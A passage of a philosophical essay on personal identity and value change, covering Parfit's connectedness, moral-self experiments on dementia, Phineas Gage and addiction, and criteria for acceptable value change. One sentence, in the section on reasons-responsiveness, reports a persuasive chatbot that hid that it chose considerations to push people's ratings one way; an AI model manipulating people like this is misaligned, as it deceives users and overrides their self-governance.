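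Parfit avoids the problem by distinguishing two relations, psychological connectedness and psychological continuity. Connectedness consists of direct links between a person at two times, such as a memory of an experience, an intention that the person later carries out, or a belief, desire or other psychological feature that the person still has. It comes in degrees, since there might be several thousand links between today and yesterday or only one. Parfit calls it strong when a person keeps, from one day to the next, at least half as many links as almost everyone ordinarily does. Continuity consists of overlapping chains of strong connectedness.

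The donor at 40 remembers few of the days she lived at 25 and may have dropped many of the plans she had then, so she is only weakly connected to her younger self. But on each day in between, she was strongly connected to herself the day before, and this chain of connections makes her continuous with her younger self. On the psychological theory Parfit sets out, she is therefore numerically the same person, provided the continuity has the right kind of cause and nobody else is also continuous with her younger self.

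The condition about causes affects whether a change of values preserves continuity. On the narrowest version of the theory, even a radical change of character preserves continuity if it comes about in a normal way, such as by growing older, by deliberate effort or in response to experience. A radical, unwanted change that someone produced by tampering with the brain would not preserve it. Parfit preferred the two wider versions, one of which accepts any reliable cause and the other any cause. He compared unusual causes to artificial eyes, which would be just as good as natural ones if they gave a blind person the same visual experiences.

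### Counting and weighing the links

Parfit's threshold is already a measure of minimal change. Like the earlier estimate of ordinary drift, it takes normal life as the baseline, and it sets a limit on how much a person can lose in a day and still count as strongly connected. But Parfit does not explain how to count or weight the links, and he says nobody can plausibly define "enough" connectedness precisely.

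Values are hard to count because they have no natural units. A woman's commitment to honesty might be one link, or hundreds if we count each belief, habit and intention that depends on it. We would also have to decide how to count a value that has become less important to her without disappearing.

How much weight each link gets can change whether someone counts as the same person. In a made-up example, a woman normally has 1,000 links from one day to the next, of which 50 are values and 950 are memories, beliefs, skills and so on. After an operation, she wakes with all 950 of those but none of the 50 values.

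| Weight of each value, if every other link counts as 1 | Normal total | What she keeps | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 950 | 95% |
| 10 | 1,450 | 950 | 66% |
| 20 | 1,950 | 950 | 49% |

If every link counts equally, she passes the test easily, even though she no longer cares about anything she cared about the day before. She fails only if a value counts about 20 times as much as, say, a memory of lunch. Parfit probably would not have counted every link equally, since he wrote that he would rather suffer amnesia than have surgery that gave him a quite different and obnoxious character.

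The threshold also applies to one day at a time, so it hardly limits slow change. A person who lost 1 per cent of her remaining original links every day, while forming new ones, would pass the test each day but keep under 3 per cent of the originals after a year. Someone who wants to know how much of herself a slow procedure would preserve therefore needs to consider her direct connectedness from beginning to end, as well as across each step.

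### Fitting a change into a life story

Narrative accounts of identity start instead from the question of which actions, experiences and traits truly belong to a person. In *The Constitution of Selves* (1996), the philosopher Marya Schechtman answered that they are the ones that fit into the story by which the person understands her life. The person need not write the story down, but she should be able to explain parts of it when asked, and it should broadly agree with the facts.

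On this kind of account, a large change can do less damage to identity than a small one. A banker who retrains as a nurse after his daughter dies of leukaemia has new priorities, friends and plans, but he can easily explain how he came to have them. Another man wakes from an anaesthetic to find he no longer cares about the music he has loved for forty years. He has lost far fewer links to his earlier self than the banker has, but he can explain the loss only as something that happened to his brain.

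Whether a change fits a person's life story is an unreliable test on its own, because people can fit almost anything into their story. A man whom a cult has deliberately isolated from his family may tell a clearer story about his life than he could before. Requiring the story to agree with the facts rules out false ones, but his may be accurate about everything except how much the cult influenced him. Other people seem not to need a story. The philosopher Galen Strawson has objected that he has little sense of his life as a narrative and is no worse off for it.

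The result of the test also depends on when someone applies it. The man who lost his love of music may be able to make sense of the loss ten years later, after he has taken up gardening. A researcher who interviewed him a week after the operation would then reach a different conclusion from one who waited. It therefore seems best to record the size of a change separately from whether the person can make sense of it.

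### Moral traits and memory

In five experiments, Strohminger and Nichols (2014) found that ordinary people considered moral traits more essential to identity than any other part of the mind. They also considered memory fairly important, particularly emotional memory and memory of one's own life. Perception and basic cognition mattered least. In a typical question, participants judged whether a man called Jim was still the same person if he could remember nothing from before an accident but otherwise thought and acted as he always had. They thought he would be less like the same person if he had lost his honesty or empathy instead.

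The ranking seems secure. *The essential moral self*, an entry in FORRT's online catalogue of replications, lists a successful replication by Feldman and Wong in 2025. Everett, Skorburg and Savulescu (2020) report in *The moral self and moral duties* that the pattern also appears in children aged 8 to 10, and in adults whether they think about themselves, a friend or a stranger. They suggest that morality ranks so high because losing one's conscience would harm many more people than losing one's memories.

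Not everyone gives moral traits so much weight. *Investigating the Moral Self*, a summary of research on the effect, reports that people with more psychopathic traits favoured moral information less, or not at all, when they judged identity.

### Relatives of people with dementia or ALS

People may react differently when the changed person is someone they love. Strohminger and Nichols (2015) surveyed 248 relatives, mostly spouses, of people with one of three diseases. Frontotemporal dementia damages the front of the brain and often makes people dishonest, tactless or indifferent to others' feelings. Alzheimer's disease typically damages memory. Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) mainly affects movement, so it served as a comparison.

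The table gives the average answers to the four questions about identity, and to one about how far the illness had impaired daily life.

| Question | ALS (58 patients) | Alzheimer's (114) | Frontotemporal dementia (76) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still the same person underneath? (1 to 5, 5 = completely) | 4.22 | 3.37 | 2.99 |
| Do you still know who the patient is? (1 to 5, 5 = completely) | 4.59 | 3.77 | 3.41 |
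| Does the patient ever seem like a stranger? (1 to 4, 4 = all the time) | 1.41 | 2.02 | 2.30 |
| How deep are the changes? (0 to 100) | 54.0 | 75.1 | 80.6 |
| How impaired is daily life? (1 to 5) | 4.05 | 3.81 | 3.92 |

Of three diseases that disrupted daily life about equally, relatives saw the greatest change of identity in frontotemporal dementia and the least in ALS. Even for frontotemporal dementia, relatives' average answer to whether the patient was the same person underneath was at the middle of the scale.

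To find out which symptoms accounted for these differences, the researchers fitted a structural equation model. This kind of model uses several imperfect answers to estimate each underlying quality, then estimates how strongly each quality predicts the outcome when the others stay the same. The model included change in 15 moral traits, such as honesty, loyalty and compassion, and change in 15 traits with little moral content, such as curiosity and humour. It also included memory loss, language loss, difficulty with movement, depression and the length of the illness.

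Moral change was the strongest predictor of perceived identity change, with a standardised coefficient of 0.73, followed by language loss at 0.15. Two patients who differed by one standard deviation in moral change, but were equal on everything else in the model, would differ by an estimated 0.73 standard deviations in how changed they seemed as people. The other effects were not statistically distinguishable from zero. Together, the predictors accounted for 65 per cent of the variation in perceived identity change.

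Strohminger and Nichols concluded that memory loss had no measurable effect, but their evidence for this is weaker than their evidence about morality. Their main model used 15 ratings to measure moral change and only one to measure memory loss, and a less reliable measure makes an effect look smaller. When they analysed the Alzheimer's patients separately, with five ratings of memory, the coefficient for memory loss rose to 0.28. It was still not statistically significant (p = 0.097), but it was about half as large as the coefficient for moral change in the same model, so it gives little reason to think memory loss has no effect.

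The size of the moral effect is also uncertain, because the same relative rated both the patient's morals and identity. A husband who feels hurt by his wife's coldness may answer both sets of questions more harshly. The researchers found that perceived identity change could statistically account for the link between moral decline and a worse relationship. But a worse relationship could also lead relatives to perceive more change, and a survey taken at one time cannot rule this out.

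The study also measured traits and behaviour rather than values. A patient who insults his guests may have kept his values but lost self-control, like a gambler who cannot stop.

### The Phineas Gage effect

In 1848 an explosion drove an iron rod through the head of Phineas Gage, an American railway worker. Some people who knew him reported that he was crueller afterwards and "no longer Gage". Philosophers have often used his story as evidence that a person who changes enough becomes someone else. In *Personal identity and the Phineas Gage effect*, Tobia (2015) tested whether people react this way only because of how much Gage changed, or also because he changed for the worse.

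In the first experiment, 140 people read one of two stories about a man named Phineas who changed after an accident. In one, he went from being kind and enjoying helping people to being cruel and enjoying harming them. In the other, he went from cruel to kind. Participants then read about two characters who disagreed over what had happened. Art thought that the man after the accident was still Phineas, while Bart thought that Phineas had died and a different person now existed. Participants picked a number from 1 to 7, where 1 meant siding firmly with Art and 7 meant siding firmly with Bart. The average was 3.26 when Phineas became cruel and 2.61 when he became kind.

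Tobia found a similar difference in a second experiment, based on Parfit's story of a young Russian nobleman who fears that he will lose his ideals. The average was 3.63 when the man abandoned his plan to give his land to the peasants, and 2.85 when he changed his mind in favour of giving it away. This result is less reliable because the paper's test statistics are inconsistent.

All four averages fall on Art's side of the scale. Participants on the whole thought the changed man was the same person, but they were less sure when he had become worse.

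People judge improvement and decline differently, which makes it hard to measure identity by distance, because the distance from kind to cruel is the same as the distance from cruel to kind. Tobia illustrates the problem with *Flowers for Algernon*, a novel about a man with an intellectual disability who becomes highly intelligent after surgery and then loses his new abilities. Some readers see the improvement as bringing out who he really was and the decline as a kind of death, although he ends up much as he began.

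Tobia sets out two ways to respond. One is that the direction of a change has nothing to do with identity, so people's reactions to the Gage story are unreliable evidence about identity. The other is that direction does matter, so whether someone is the same person depends partly on what is good. Anyone who takes the second view has to explain why Gage would still be his mother's son and owe his taxes. The simpler explanation is that direction affects how people feel about a change more than it affects whether the person still exists.

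### Addiction and the "true self"

In *Addiction, Identity, Morality*, Earp, Skorburg and colleagues (2019) looked for the same effect in a more familiar kind of change. Across six studies, 3,620 Americans read about someone, usually a man called Jim, whose life changed when he started or stopped taking a drug. They then rated from 0 to 100 how far he had become a different person.

| Study and story | Change for the worse | Change for the better |
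|---|---|---|
| 1: becomes addicted, or recovers | 74.4 | 65.1 |
| 2: the same stories | 66.7 | 66.4 |
| Repeat of study 1 | 70.9 | 67.4 |
| 3: recreational drug, moral effects stated | 77.5 | 66.2 |
| 3: medicine, moral effects stated | 69.0 | 61.5 |
| 4: recreational drug, five characters | 77.4 | 68.1 |
| 4: medicine, five characters | 72.7 | 64.2 |
| 5: recreational drug makes Jim worse or better | 77.0 | 68.0 |
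| 5: medicine makes Jim worse or better | 75.5 | 74.6 |
| 6: Jim had wanted the change | 75.5 | 76.0 |
| 6: Jim had not wanted the change | 83.0 | 76.6 |

When the stories mentioned only addiction, the effect of direction was unreliable. It disappeared in study 2 and was small and not statistically significant in the repeat of study 1. The effect was clearer when the stories described a moral change, for example in how reliable Jim was as a friend, though it still did not appear every time. Direction added at most about 11 points, and every average was above 60, so participants thought that people who improved had also changed a great deal.

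Earp and colleagues explain this pattern with the theory that people assume everyone has a "true self" that is good deep down, so someone who becomes kinder seems to move towards it and someone who becomes crueller seems to move away. In study 4, participants placed characters who became worse on a recreational drug further from their true selves than characters who became better by giving one up (81 against 27 points out of 100).

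Study 6 tested a rival explanation, drawn from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's idea that people are most themselves when they act on desires they want to have. Some participants read that Jim had wanted to become a "bad boy" before the drug made him one. They rated him no more changed than a Jim who had wanted to become good and did. Wanting a change may therefore affect whether someone seems the same person afterward, even when other people disapprove of the change. But the effect was small, and the study measured what strangers thought of Jim.

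### What people mean by "not the same person"

None of these experiments shows that a moral change can end one person's existence and begin another's. In 2018 Christina Starmans and Paul Bloom objected that the research confuses numerical identity with similarity. When a mother says that her son is not the same person since he became addicted, she means that he has changed a great deal, not that he is dead and another man has taken his place.

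The wording of the questions makes this objection hard to dismiss. Earp and colleagues asked whether Jim was "pretty different from what he used to be all about", which assumes that he and the earlier Jim are the same man. They acknowledge this and say they were not trying to measure numerical identity. Tobia describes Bart's view much more clearly, since Bart thinks that Phineas has died. Tobia's participants mostly sided with Art.

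In English, "the same" can mean either numerical identity or similarity, so the two are easy to confuse. Lithuanian has separate phrases, *tas pats* for numerical identity and *toks pats* for similarity. Everett and colleagues describe an experiment by Renatas Berniūnas and Vilius Dranseika in which Lithuanian speakers were more likely to agree that a man who had lost his memory was the same person when the question made the numerical meaning clear. The experiment did not test how they would judge a man who had lost his conscience.

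Similarity alone can't explain the effect of direction, because the kind man and the cruel man differ equally in both of Tobia's stories. Knobe offers a better explanation in *Personal Identity and Dual Character Concepts*. He compares "Phineas" to words such as "scientist". A physics professor who ignores all evidence against her theory is a scientist in one sense, since she runs experiments and publishes papers. In another sense she is not truly a scientist, because she doesn't care about what science is for. People may likewise judge that the injured man is obviously Phineas in the sense that he can withdraw money from Phineas's bank account, but that he no longer embodies the values Phineas stood for.

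Knobe points out that such judgements also express disapproval. Calling a song "not really hip-hop" is an insult only if the song is, in the ordinary sense, hip-hop. Similarly, the gambler's wife may be complaining that her husband has failed to live up to who he is, which makes sense only if he is still her husband.

Knobe's account has an odd consequence for minimal change. A person may fall short of her own deepest values. If honesty is one of those values, a procedure that made her more honest could make her more truly herself than leaving her alone would, even though it would make her less similar to how she is now.

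### Duties to a changed person

Everett and colleagues tried to answer Starmans and Bloom by asking about duties. A daughter has special duties to her mother because of who her mother is, and she still has them if her mother dyes her hair or changes her job. The researchers argued that moral change should not reduce people's sense of duty if they think of it only as a loss of similarity.

Participants imagined that a mad scientist had swapped the brains of someone close to them and a stranger. Depending on the version, the swap left both patients' minds unchanged, erased their memories or destroyed their consciences. In the first study (290 people), participants could save only one patient's life. In the second (288 people), they could take one patient home and care for that patient until death. The table shows the percentage who chose neither patient.

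| Answer | Minds unchanged | Memories lost | Conscience lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1: neither patient is my loved one | 18% | 32% | 40% |
| Study 1: I would save neither | 7% | 5% | 23% |
| Study 2: neither patient is my loved one | 26% | 31% | 33% |
| Study 2: I would care for neither | 16% | 28% | 32% |

The first study supports the reply, since the loss of conscience affected both perceived identity and the willingness to save a life. The second study, which was preregistered, did not replicate the effect on identity. Participants rated the patient with their loved one's brain as equally likely to be their loved one in all three versions, but felt less duty to care for the patient after either kind of loss.

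The second result weakens the argument, because people's sense of duty fell when their judgement of identity did not. They may have felt less duty for other reasons. A woman might refuse to take home a brother without a conscience because he is dangerous or no longer cares about her, while never doubting that he is her brother. The two studies show that moral change affects how people treat one another, but they don't show whether a judgement about identity causes those effects.

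Everett and colleagues also argue that nobody can fully separate similarity from identity on a theory like Parfit's, because connectedness includes lasting attitudes and traits. This is a better defence, but it applies more to what matters in survival than to numerical identity. The gambler's wife can accept that her husband is the same man and still believe that less of what mattered about him has survived.

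Wagner raises a more general doubt about brain swaps. He argues that our idea of a person developed in a world where nobody's brain moves into another body, so intuitions about such cases are poor evidence about real people. His criticism applies to the mad scientist case but not to the dementia survey, and perhaps not to Gage. It has less force for someone considering a procedure that might one day be possible, because she has to decide about an unfamiliar case somehow. But it still gives her a reason to trust her first reaction less.

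### Choosing weights for a measure of change

If a woman wants to remain recognisable to her family, these findings support giving extra weight to values such as honesty, loyalty and care for others, but they give less support for any particular weight. The coefficient of 0.73 in the dementia study can't be used as one, because it depends on how much the patients differed in moral change and on how well the questions measured it. A survey of people with other illnesses could produce a different figure even if relatives cared about the same things. None of the experiments identifies an amount of change beyond which a person ceases to exist.

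The extra weight would also be uneven across the values in Schwartz's circle. The 15 moral traits in the dementia study included compassion and generosity, which are close to benevolence, and obedience and duty, which are closer to conformity. The study classed adventurousness, curiosity and creativity as non-moral. A sculptor who has given up money and marriage for her work may consider her independence and need to create more important than her obedience. If she woke up content with an office job, a measure that used other people's average weights would record only a small change.

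The philosopher Robert Nozick held that the weight a person gives to memory, character, body and other features helps determine which future person would be her. In experiments based on his theory, Woike and colleagues asked 1,525 people to settle claims to money or an inheritance after an imaginary accident had split one person into two. Most participants decided by memory, personality and other psychological features, and gave some weight to the body and social relations. Many said that both of the resulting people were the original, which is impossible if they meant numerical identity. The weight people give to each feature can therefore be evidence of what they care about even when their judgements of identity are inconsistent.

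Nozick's claim seems too strong as a claim about numerical identity, because a person cannot guarantee her survival by deciding that only her name counts. It is more plausible as a claim about what matters in survival, since a person's own concerns should affect how bad a given loss would be for her. A person considering a procedure should therefore set the weights herself beforehand. Her relatives can provide their own weights as a separate check, since they may care about losses she has overlooked. It also makes sense to record the amount of change separately from whether anyone considers it an improvement, because a single combined score could make a drastic improvement look like a small change.

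## Which ways of changing are acceptable to the person changed

Two people can change by the same amount, towards the same value, and still differ in whether anything wrong has happened to them. Suppose Miriam and Owen both scored 2 for tradition on a values questionnaire at 30 and 5 at 36, and their other values changed by matching amounts. Miriam had started going to evening services with a neighbour because she liked the singing. Over six years she read, argued with the neighbour, stopped attending for a winter and went back. Owen had booked a fortnight at a country retreat because he was tired. The organisers put a drug in the food that made guests suggestible and played recorded sermons while they slept. He went home devout and has never found out why.

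Owen and Miriam are both glad to have changed, yet most people would say that the organisers wronged Owen and that nobody wronged Miriam. Their values changed by the same amount and they adopted the same new value, so the explanation must lie in how each change came about. Philosophers have considered whether the person approved of the change beforehand, whether she approved of it afterwards, what part reasons played, and how much control she had over the process.

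### Approval beforehand

Approval in advance matters most when a change works directly on the brain. An antidepressant doesn't work by offering the patient reasons, so she can't argue with it as she could with a friend. If it also alters what she cares about, the change is more like Owen's fortnight than Miriam's six years. But few people would object if she understood the likely effects and agreed to them beforehand. Christman (1991) writes more generally in *Autonomy and Personal History* that, for any process said to destroy self-government, he can imagine a person who would want to form her choices that way, and whose wish to do so is her own.

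Depression also makes approval hard to interpret. A severely depressed man may refuse treatment because he sees no point in getting better, so his refusal reflects the illness as well as his values. Another patient may feel so worthless that he would agree to anything.

Miriam is a clearer counterexample to the view that a change is acceptable only if the person approved of it in advance. At 30 she would have laughed at the idea of keeping a fast and would certainly have refused a pill to make her devout. On that view, her change would be unacceptable, and so would much of the change that comes with growing up.

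Approving a change in advance is not always enough to make it acceptable, either. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience transformative if it changes what a person values and she can't know what it is like until she has it. Becoming a parent may be an example. Anyone who agrees to such an experience is approving something she can't fully imagine.

### Approval afterwards

Someone who has gone through a change knows what it is like, so her judgement of it should be better informed. Relying on her judgement works well when her standards have stayed the same. For example, a smoker who wanted to quit, and whose family hid his cigarettes, can say a year later whether the help was worth the annoyance.

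The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein used a test of this kind for "nudges", which are ways of presenting options that steer people without taking any option away. A cafeteria manager who puts fruit at eye level and cakes at the back is nudging customers. Under their test, a nudge should make people better off "as judged by themselves". Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, acknowledges that this criterion is ambiguous. It is easiest to apply when people already know what they want, even if they lack the self-control to act on it, and much harder when the nudge itself produces the preference by which they later judge it.

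*Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences* (Collins, 2018) quotes an example from Sunstein. Mary's health insurance starts automatically on the Bronze plan, which is cheap but covers less. She prefers Bronze and has no interest in switching. In a parallel world, her insurance starts on the expensive Gold plan, and she prefers Gold. Because Mary sincerely approves of whichever plan she starts on, an administrator can't use her approval to decide which one to give her.

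The difficulty is greater when the choice changes a person's life. Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, argue that for transformative experiences the criterion has no unique answer, because people might be happy whichever option they chose. They suggest that measures of welfare could settle some of these cases, but it is doubtful that two such different lives can be compared on one scale.

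A small calculation shows why approval is weak evidence when the change has manufactured it. Suppose a change is as likely to be bad for a person as good. If 80 per cent of people approve after a good change and 20 per cent after a bad one, learning that someone approves raises the probability that the change was good from 50 to 80 per cent:

0.5 × 0.8 ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

If conditioning makes 95 per cent of people approve in either case, the probability stays at 50 per cent, so Owen's gratitude carries no information, however sincere it is.

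Telling Owen about the drug and the recordings might help, since he could then judge his faith knowing where it came from. But Christman points out that conditioning can be strong enough to survive this, so Owen might listen carefully and still say he was lucky the organisers found him.

A person can also approve of a value but not of how they acquired it. Christman's later paper, *Defending Historical Autonomy* (1993), gives the example of loving the ability to play the piano while hating the methods of the crotchety teacher who instilled it. An interviewer who asked only "Are you glad?" would miss this difference, so it would be better to ask separately about the value and how the person acquired it.

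An obvious repair is to require that the person approve of the change both before and after it. In *Nudging for Changing Selves*, a Cardiff University blog post, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew gives a case in which even this seems insufficient. A woman values parenthood slightly more than a child-free life. If she becomes a parent, she will value both much less than she does now, but will still prefer parenthood. If she doesn't, her values will stay the same.

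| | Value she gives to parenthood | Value she gives to a child-free life |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 9 | 8 |
| Later, if she becomes a parent | 3 | 2 |
| Later, if she stays child-free | 9 | 8 |

Suppose a woman values parenthood at 9 and a child-free life at 8, and someone nudges her into parenthood. Once she is a parent, she values parenthood at 3 and a child-free life at 2, so she approves of the nudge at both times. But if she had stayed child-free, she would have valued her life at 8 instead of 3. Instead of asking for approval at both times, Pettigrew combines the values a person holds at different times, as he does in his general theory of choice. With equal weights, parenthood averages 6 (from 9 and 3) and the child-free life averages 8, so the nudge fails this test.

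This gives a sensible answer about the parent, provided that her numbers mean the same thing at both times. It doesn't explain what is wrong with Owen's fortnight. If his new life is worth enough to him, the combined score could favour the drug, because the score doesn't depend on how he came to have his new values.

### Endorsement, reasons and personal history

Harry Frankfurt's theory of free will (1971), as Cyr (2018) describes it in *Carving a Life from Legacy*, concerns whether a person approves of her own desires when she acts. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as exercise or relax. A second-order desire is a desire about first-order desires, such as wanting to act on the desire to exercise rather than the desire to relax. A person's will is the first-order desire that moves her to act, and her will is free if she is free to have the will she wants.

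Owen passes this test because he wants to pray and wants that desire to move him. Frankfurt accepted that someone else might be responsible for a person having free will, so on his account the retreat is irrelevant to whether Owen prays freely.

Cyr adapts a harsher case from the philosopher Alfred Mele. Beth was selfish and rather cruel at school, and worked for years to become kind. Chuck tortured animals as a boy, sometimes felt guilty about it, and trained himself out of the guilt. One night a team of psychologists erases Beth's values and replaces them with Chuck's, but leaves her memories intact. She wakes with a desire to kill a neighbour. The desire surprises her, but she thinks it over, finds it fits everything she now values, and kills him. She wanted to act on that desire, so she meets Frankfurt's conditions, though many people find it hard to believe she acted freely.

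Cyr defends Frankfurt by pointing out that nobody chose the character they started life with. If people had to control the character they act from in order to act freely, no one could begin to be free. He illustrates this with a story by Greg Egan, whose narrator, Mark, can feel no pleasure after treatment for a brain tumour. A surgeon gives Mark an artificial network built from the brain records of 4,000 dead men, and Mark then sets his own tastes with a mental slider. He decides that everyone has to make a life out of what they inherit, and that he only had to face the details more starkly.

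The defence may be right about freedom, but that doesn't settle whether a change is acceptable. Beth might kill her neighbour freely and still be a victim of the psychologists. She also lost values she had spent years acquiring, whereas a baby's first character replaces no earlier values.

Other accounts require more than endorsement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) describes theories that say a person governs herself only if her motives respond to a wide enough range of reasons. On related theories, she must be able to assess her motives in the light of her other beliefs and desires. A woman whose upbringing had left her unable to question her attitudes would fail the second requirement, and her "programmers" would in effect be governing her.

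The idea that a change should respond to reasons fits the cases of Miriam and Owen well. Miriam would have left the congregation if she had found that it bullied its members, whereas the recordings would have changed Owen whatever they recommended.

But the criterion is too strict in some cases and too lenient in others. The antidepressant doesn't work through reasons, and neither does grief, which can permanently change what a widower cares about without anyone wronging him. A manipulator, however, can work entirely through reasons. The persuasive chatbot in the Hong Kong experiment raised considerations relevant to each case, but hid that it was choosing them to push the person's rating in one direction.

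Christman's answer is to look at how a desire developed. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes his conditions for a person to be autonomous, or self-governing, with respect to a desire. In plainer words, they are:

1. She did not resist the desire's development when she attended to it, or would not have resisted if she had attended to it.
2. Her lack of resistance did not come from anything that inhibits self-reflection.
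3. Her reflection is at least minimally rational and involves no self-deception.

Christman later said the model should also cover values and character traits. Miriam meets the conditions, since she paid attention throughout and even stopped for a winter. Owen would surely have objected if he had woken to find a loudspeaker under the bed. If the drug had kept him from objecting, he would have failed the second condition instead.

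The test depends on how a person would have reacted, and Christman admits that irrelevant accidents could affect this. If Owen had discovered the loudspeaker on the evening after a bereavement, he might have asked the organisers to leave it on. The result also depends on who does the imagined reflecting. Beth can still reason well with her new values, so if she reviews the overnight change the next morning, she may find nothing to resist. The test gives the right answer about her only if the reviewer is Beth as she was when she went to bed.

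Christman revised his account in 2009, and the test is now whether a person would feel alienated from a trait if she reflected at length on it and on how she came by it. To be alienated, she would have to find that the trait could not belong in any acceptable story of her life, and a mere lack of enthusiasm is not enough. Quante (2012), in *Autonomous by default*, objects that this test is ambiguous. If only deep alienation counts, almost any trait passes, and if milder kinds also count, the test requires more inner harmony than most people have.

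Quante prefers to presume that people are autonomous unless there is reason to question this. That seems right for ordinary drift, where people shouldn't have to prove that their values are their own. A drug given secretly is clearly a reason to question the presumption, and a new brain procedure probably is too.

### Control over the process

Ammann (2023) argues in *1. Premise one* that values are malleable and can develop in more than one direction. In a companion essay, she assesses whether a change is legitimate by looking at the process, because a change of values also changes the standard by which the person would judge the result. She considers a change legitimate to the extent that the person determined it themselves and could have slowed, stopped or redirected it.

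Ammann's examples are about jazz. Daniel finds it boring but suspects he is missing something, so he spends several weeks listening closely and going to concerts until he loves it. Elsa joins a cult that reveres jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it too. Finley's video service keeps recommending clips about jazz until Finley is obsessed. Finley could have closed the app but never set out to learn about jazz, and the company's aim of keeping people watching helped determine which clips came next. Ammann places this case between the other two, as neither clearly legitimate nor clearly illegitimate.

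One reader of Ammann's essay objected that some acceptable changes can't be interrupted. Crossing a hanging bridge may be a good idea even if stopping halfway would be dangerous. An operation could be similar, because a patient under anaesthetic has no control. The reader suggested that such a change might lack legitimacy but still be acceptable if the person would endorse it both now and with much fuller knowledge. Ammann thought this had merit but distrusted the appeal to a better-informed self, since there may be no single such self and nobody knows what it would choose. She accepted that her criterion rules out some good changes, such as pressing a button that would turn everyone against war.

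How much control a person needs over a change in her values seems to depend on how much the value matters to her. A change she didn't consent to can be harmless. Suppose a woman's flatmate plays Brahms every evening, and after a year she loves it, though she neither chose this nor noticed it happening. If he had been secretly trying to convert her, she might be annoyed, but it would be odd to call it a serious wrong. It would be a serious wrong if he had used the same patience to weaken her attachment to her family.

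Control over a change also protects a person less when the change is slow. A recruit who attends one meeting a week can leave at any time, but after each meeting she wants to leave a little less. By the time the group asks for her savings, the values that could have led her to leave have already changed.

The table applies the four criteria to five of these cases.

| Case | Approved beforehand | Approves afterwards | Responded to reasons | Could steer it | Likely verdict |
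|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miriam's six years of services | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Acceptable |
| Owen's fortnight | No | Yes | No | No | Unacceptable |
| Antidepressant, with informed consent | Yes | Usually | No | Partly, by stopping the drug | Acceptable |
| Finley's recommended videos | No | Yes | Partly | Partly | Disputed |
| The flatmate's Brahms | No | Yes | No | Partly | Acceptable |

None of the first three criteria is both necessary and sufficient, and the fourth would rule out some operations that patients have good reason to want. But Owen's case differs from the rest because the only test he passes is approval afterwards, which is also the one test that conditioning can make a person pass.

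### Working towards a value not yet grasped

It is hard to say at what point it could have been rational for Miriam to become devout. By her own standards she had little reason to at 30, and she has plenty at 36 only because she has already changed.

The philosopher Agnes Callard's answer, which Ammann summarises, is that a person can work towards a value she can't yet fully appreciate, guided by an "inchoate, anticipatory, and indirect grasp of some good". Callard calls this process aspiration and the reasons involved "proleptic". The person knows that these reasons are incomplete and expects to understand them better later.

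Someone who wants to appreciate fine cooking, for example, might start because a friend says it is worth the trouble. She eats things she doesn't much like and tries to notice what her friend notices. After some months she can taste differences she used to miss, and she then has her own reasons to care. Her original reason was poor by an expert's standards, but it was good enough to start on. Callard therefore regards aspiration as a rational way for people to guide themselves to a new value.

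Aspiration doesn't guarantee a good result. Someone who joins a cult may also have a vague sense that its members have found something, and may work hard to share it. It helps to ask whether the person could decide that the pursuit had failed. A student of cooking can conclude after a year that it isn't worth the effort, while a cult usually tells doubters that they haven't tried hard enough.

If Callard is right, we can't treat every departure from a person's present values as a loss. Omohundro's self-modifying software would, because it evaluates each possible change by the goals it already has. But Callard's aspirant already believes her values are incomplete, so keeping them unchanged would frustrate something she wants.

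The same goes for a good deal of change that nobody plans. Ammann points out that people meet situations they had never imagined and so had no view about. A value that they form in response need not push out an old one. She distinguishes replacing a value from adding one, as when a man who prizes courage comes to prize compassion too, and from refining one, as when a woman who thought honesty meant not telling lies decides that it also rules out misleading people with the truth. A questionnaire could record all three as movement, although only replacement removes anything. (An added value still competes with the older ones for time and attention.)

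Love is a familiar example of unplanned change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes it happening through steps such as a smile, a coffee and a dinner, none of which is transformative by itself. Decades later the couple have preferences and projects that neither could have imagined at the start, but few people in their position would call this a loss.

But unplanned change can also be a loss, so whether a change was planned is a poor guide to whether it leaves the person worse off. The donor who gradually stops caring about strangers may never make a decision she could later regret, and a man whose brain disease makes him indifferent to his children didn't plan to change either.

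### When preventing change does harm

Ammann's second claim is that blocking legitimate change can itself cause harm. A society that stopped people from taking up new pursuits, to keep their values from changing, would be authoritarian even if it left their existing values alone. It would subject them to arbitrary power and deny them a say in how their lives go. Ammann also argues, adapting John Stuart Mill, that people have so often been wrong about what is valuable that they should protect their ability to change their minds.

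Suppose a man hides a letter offering his girlfriend a university place because he fears how going would change her. Some would say he violates her right to "revelatory autonomy", the right to discover through her own choices who she will become. Duarte d'Almeida and MacDonald (2025) argue in *Is There a Right to Revelatory Autonomy?* that inventing a special right obscures what matters in such cases. The ordinary objections to deceiving people and making their decisions for them seem enough to explain why he should give her the letter.

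A person's values can also become harder to change without anyone forbidding it. Ammann draws on the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's account of "value collapse". People pay attention to what they value, and a precise measure of a value narrows that attention. For example, a student who cares about learning starts to watch her grade average. She then pays less attention to curiosity and wisdom, which don't affect her grades, so she has fewer chances to notice that the average leaves them out. Ammann worries that AI systems could strengthen this effect, for instance if an assistant suggested only hobbies that suited a person's existing values.

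The same danger applies to any attempt to preserve a person by preserving her scores. A procedure could leave her value priorities exactly as they were but remove her capacity to revise them. A questionnaire the next day would show no change, but she would have lost the ability that let Miriam start going to the services and could have let her stop.

Another of Ammann's readers replied that some values should never change. On this view, a person's real values are the ones she cares about for their own sake and doesn't want to lose, and what people call value change is only a change in the means of pursuing them. The reader conceded that actual people are too incoherent to have such fixed values, but thought they should work out which of their values are fundamental and keep those constant.

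Ammann considers a similar objection, that someone who learns to love poetry may only have found a new way of getting pleasure, which he valued all along. If calling pleasure his "fundamental" value means only that it is less likely to change, this is compatible with Ammann's view. If it means that the value can't change, knowing that he still values pleasure doesn't help us much in judging whether he has changed, because pleasure is so broad a goal that it fits a life of poetry and a life of gambling equally well.

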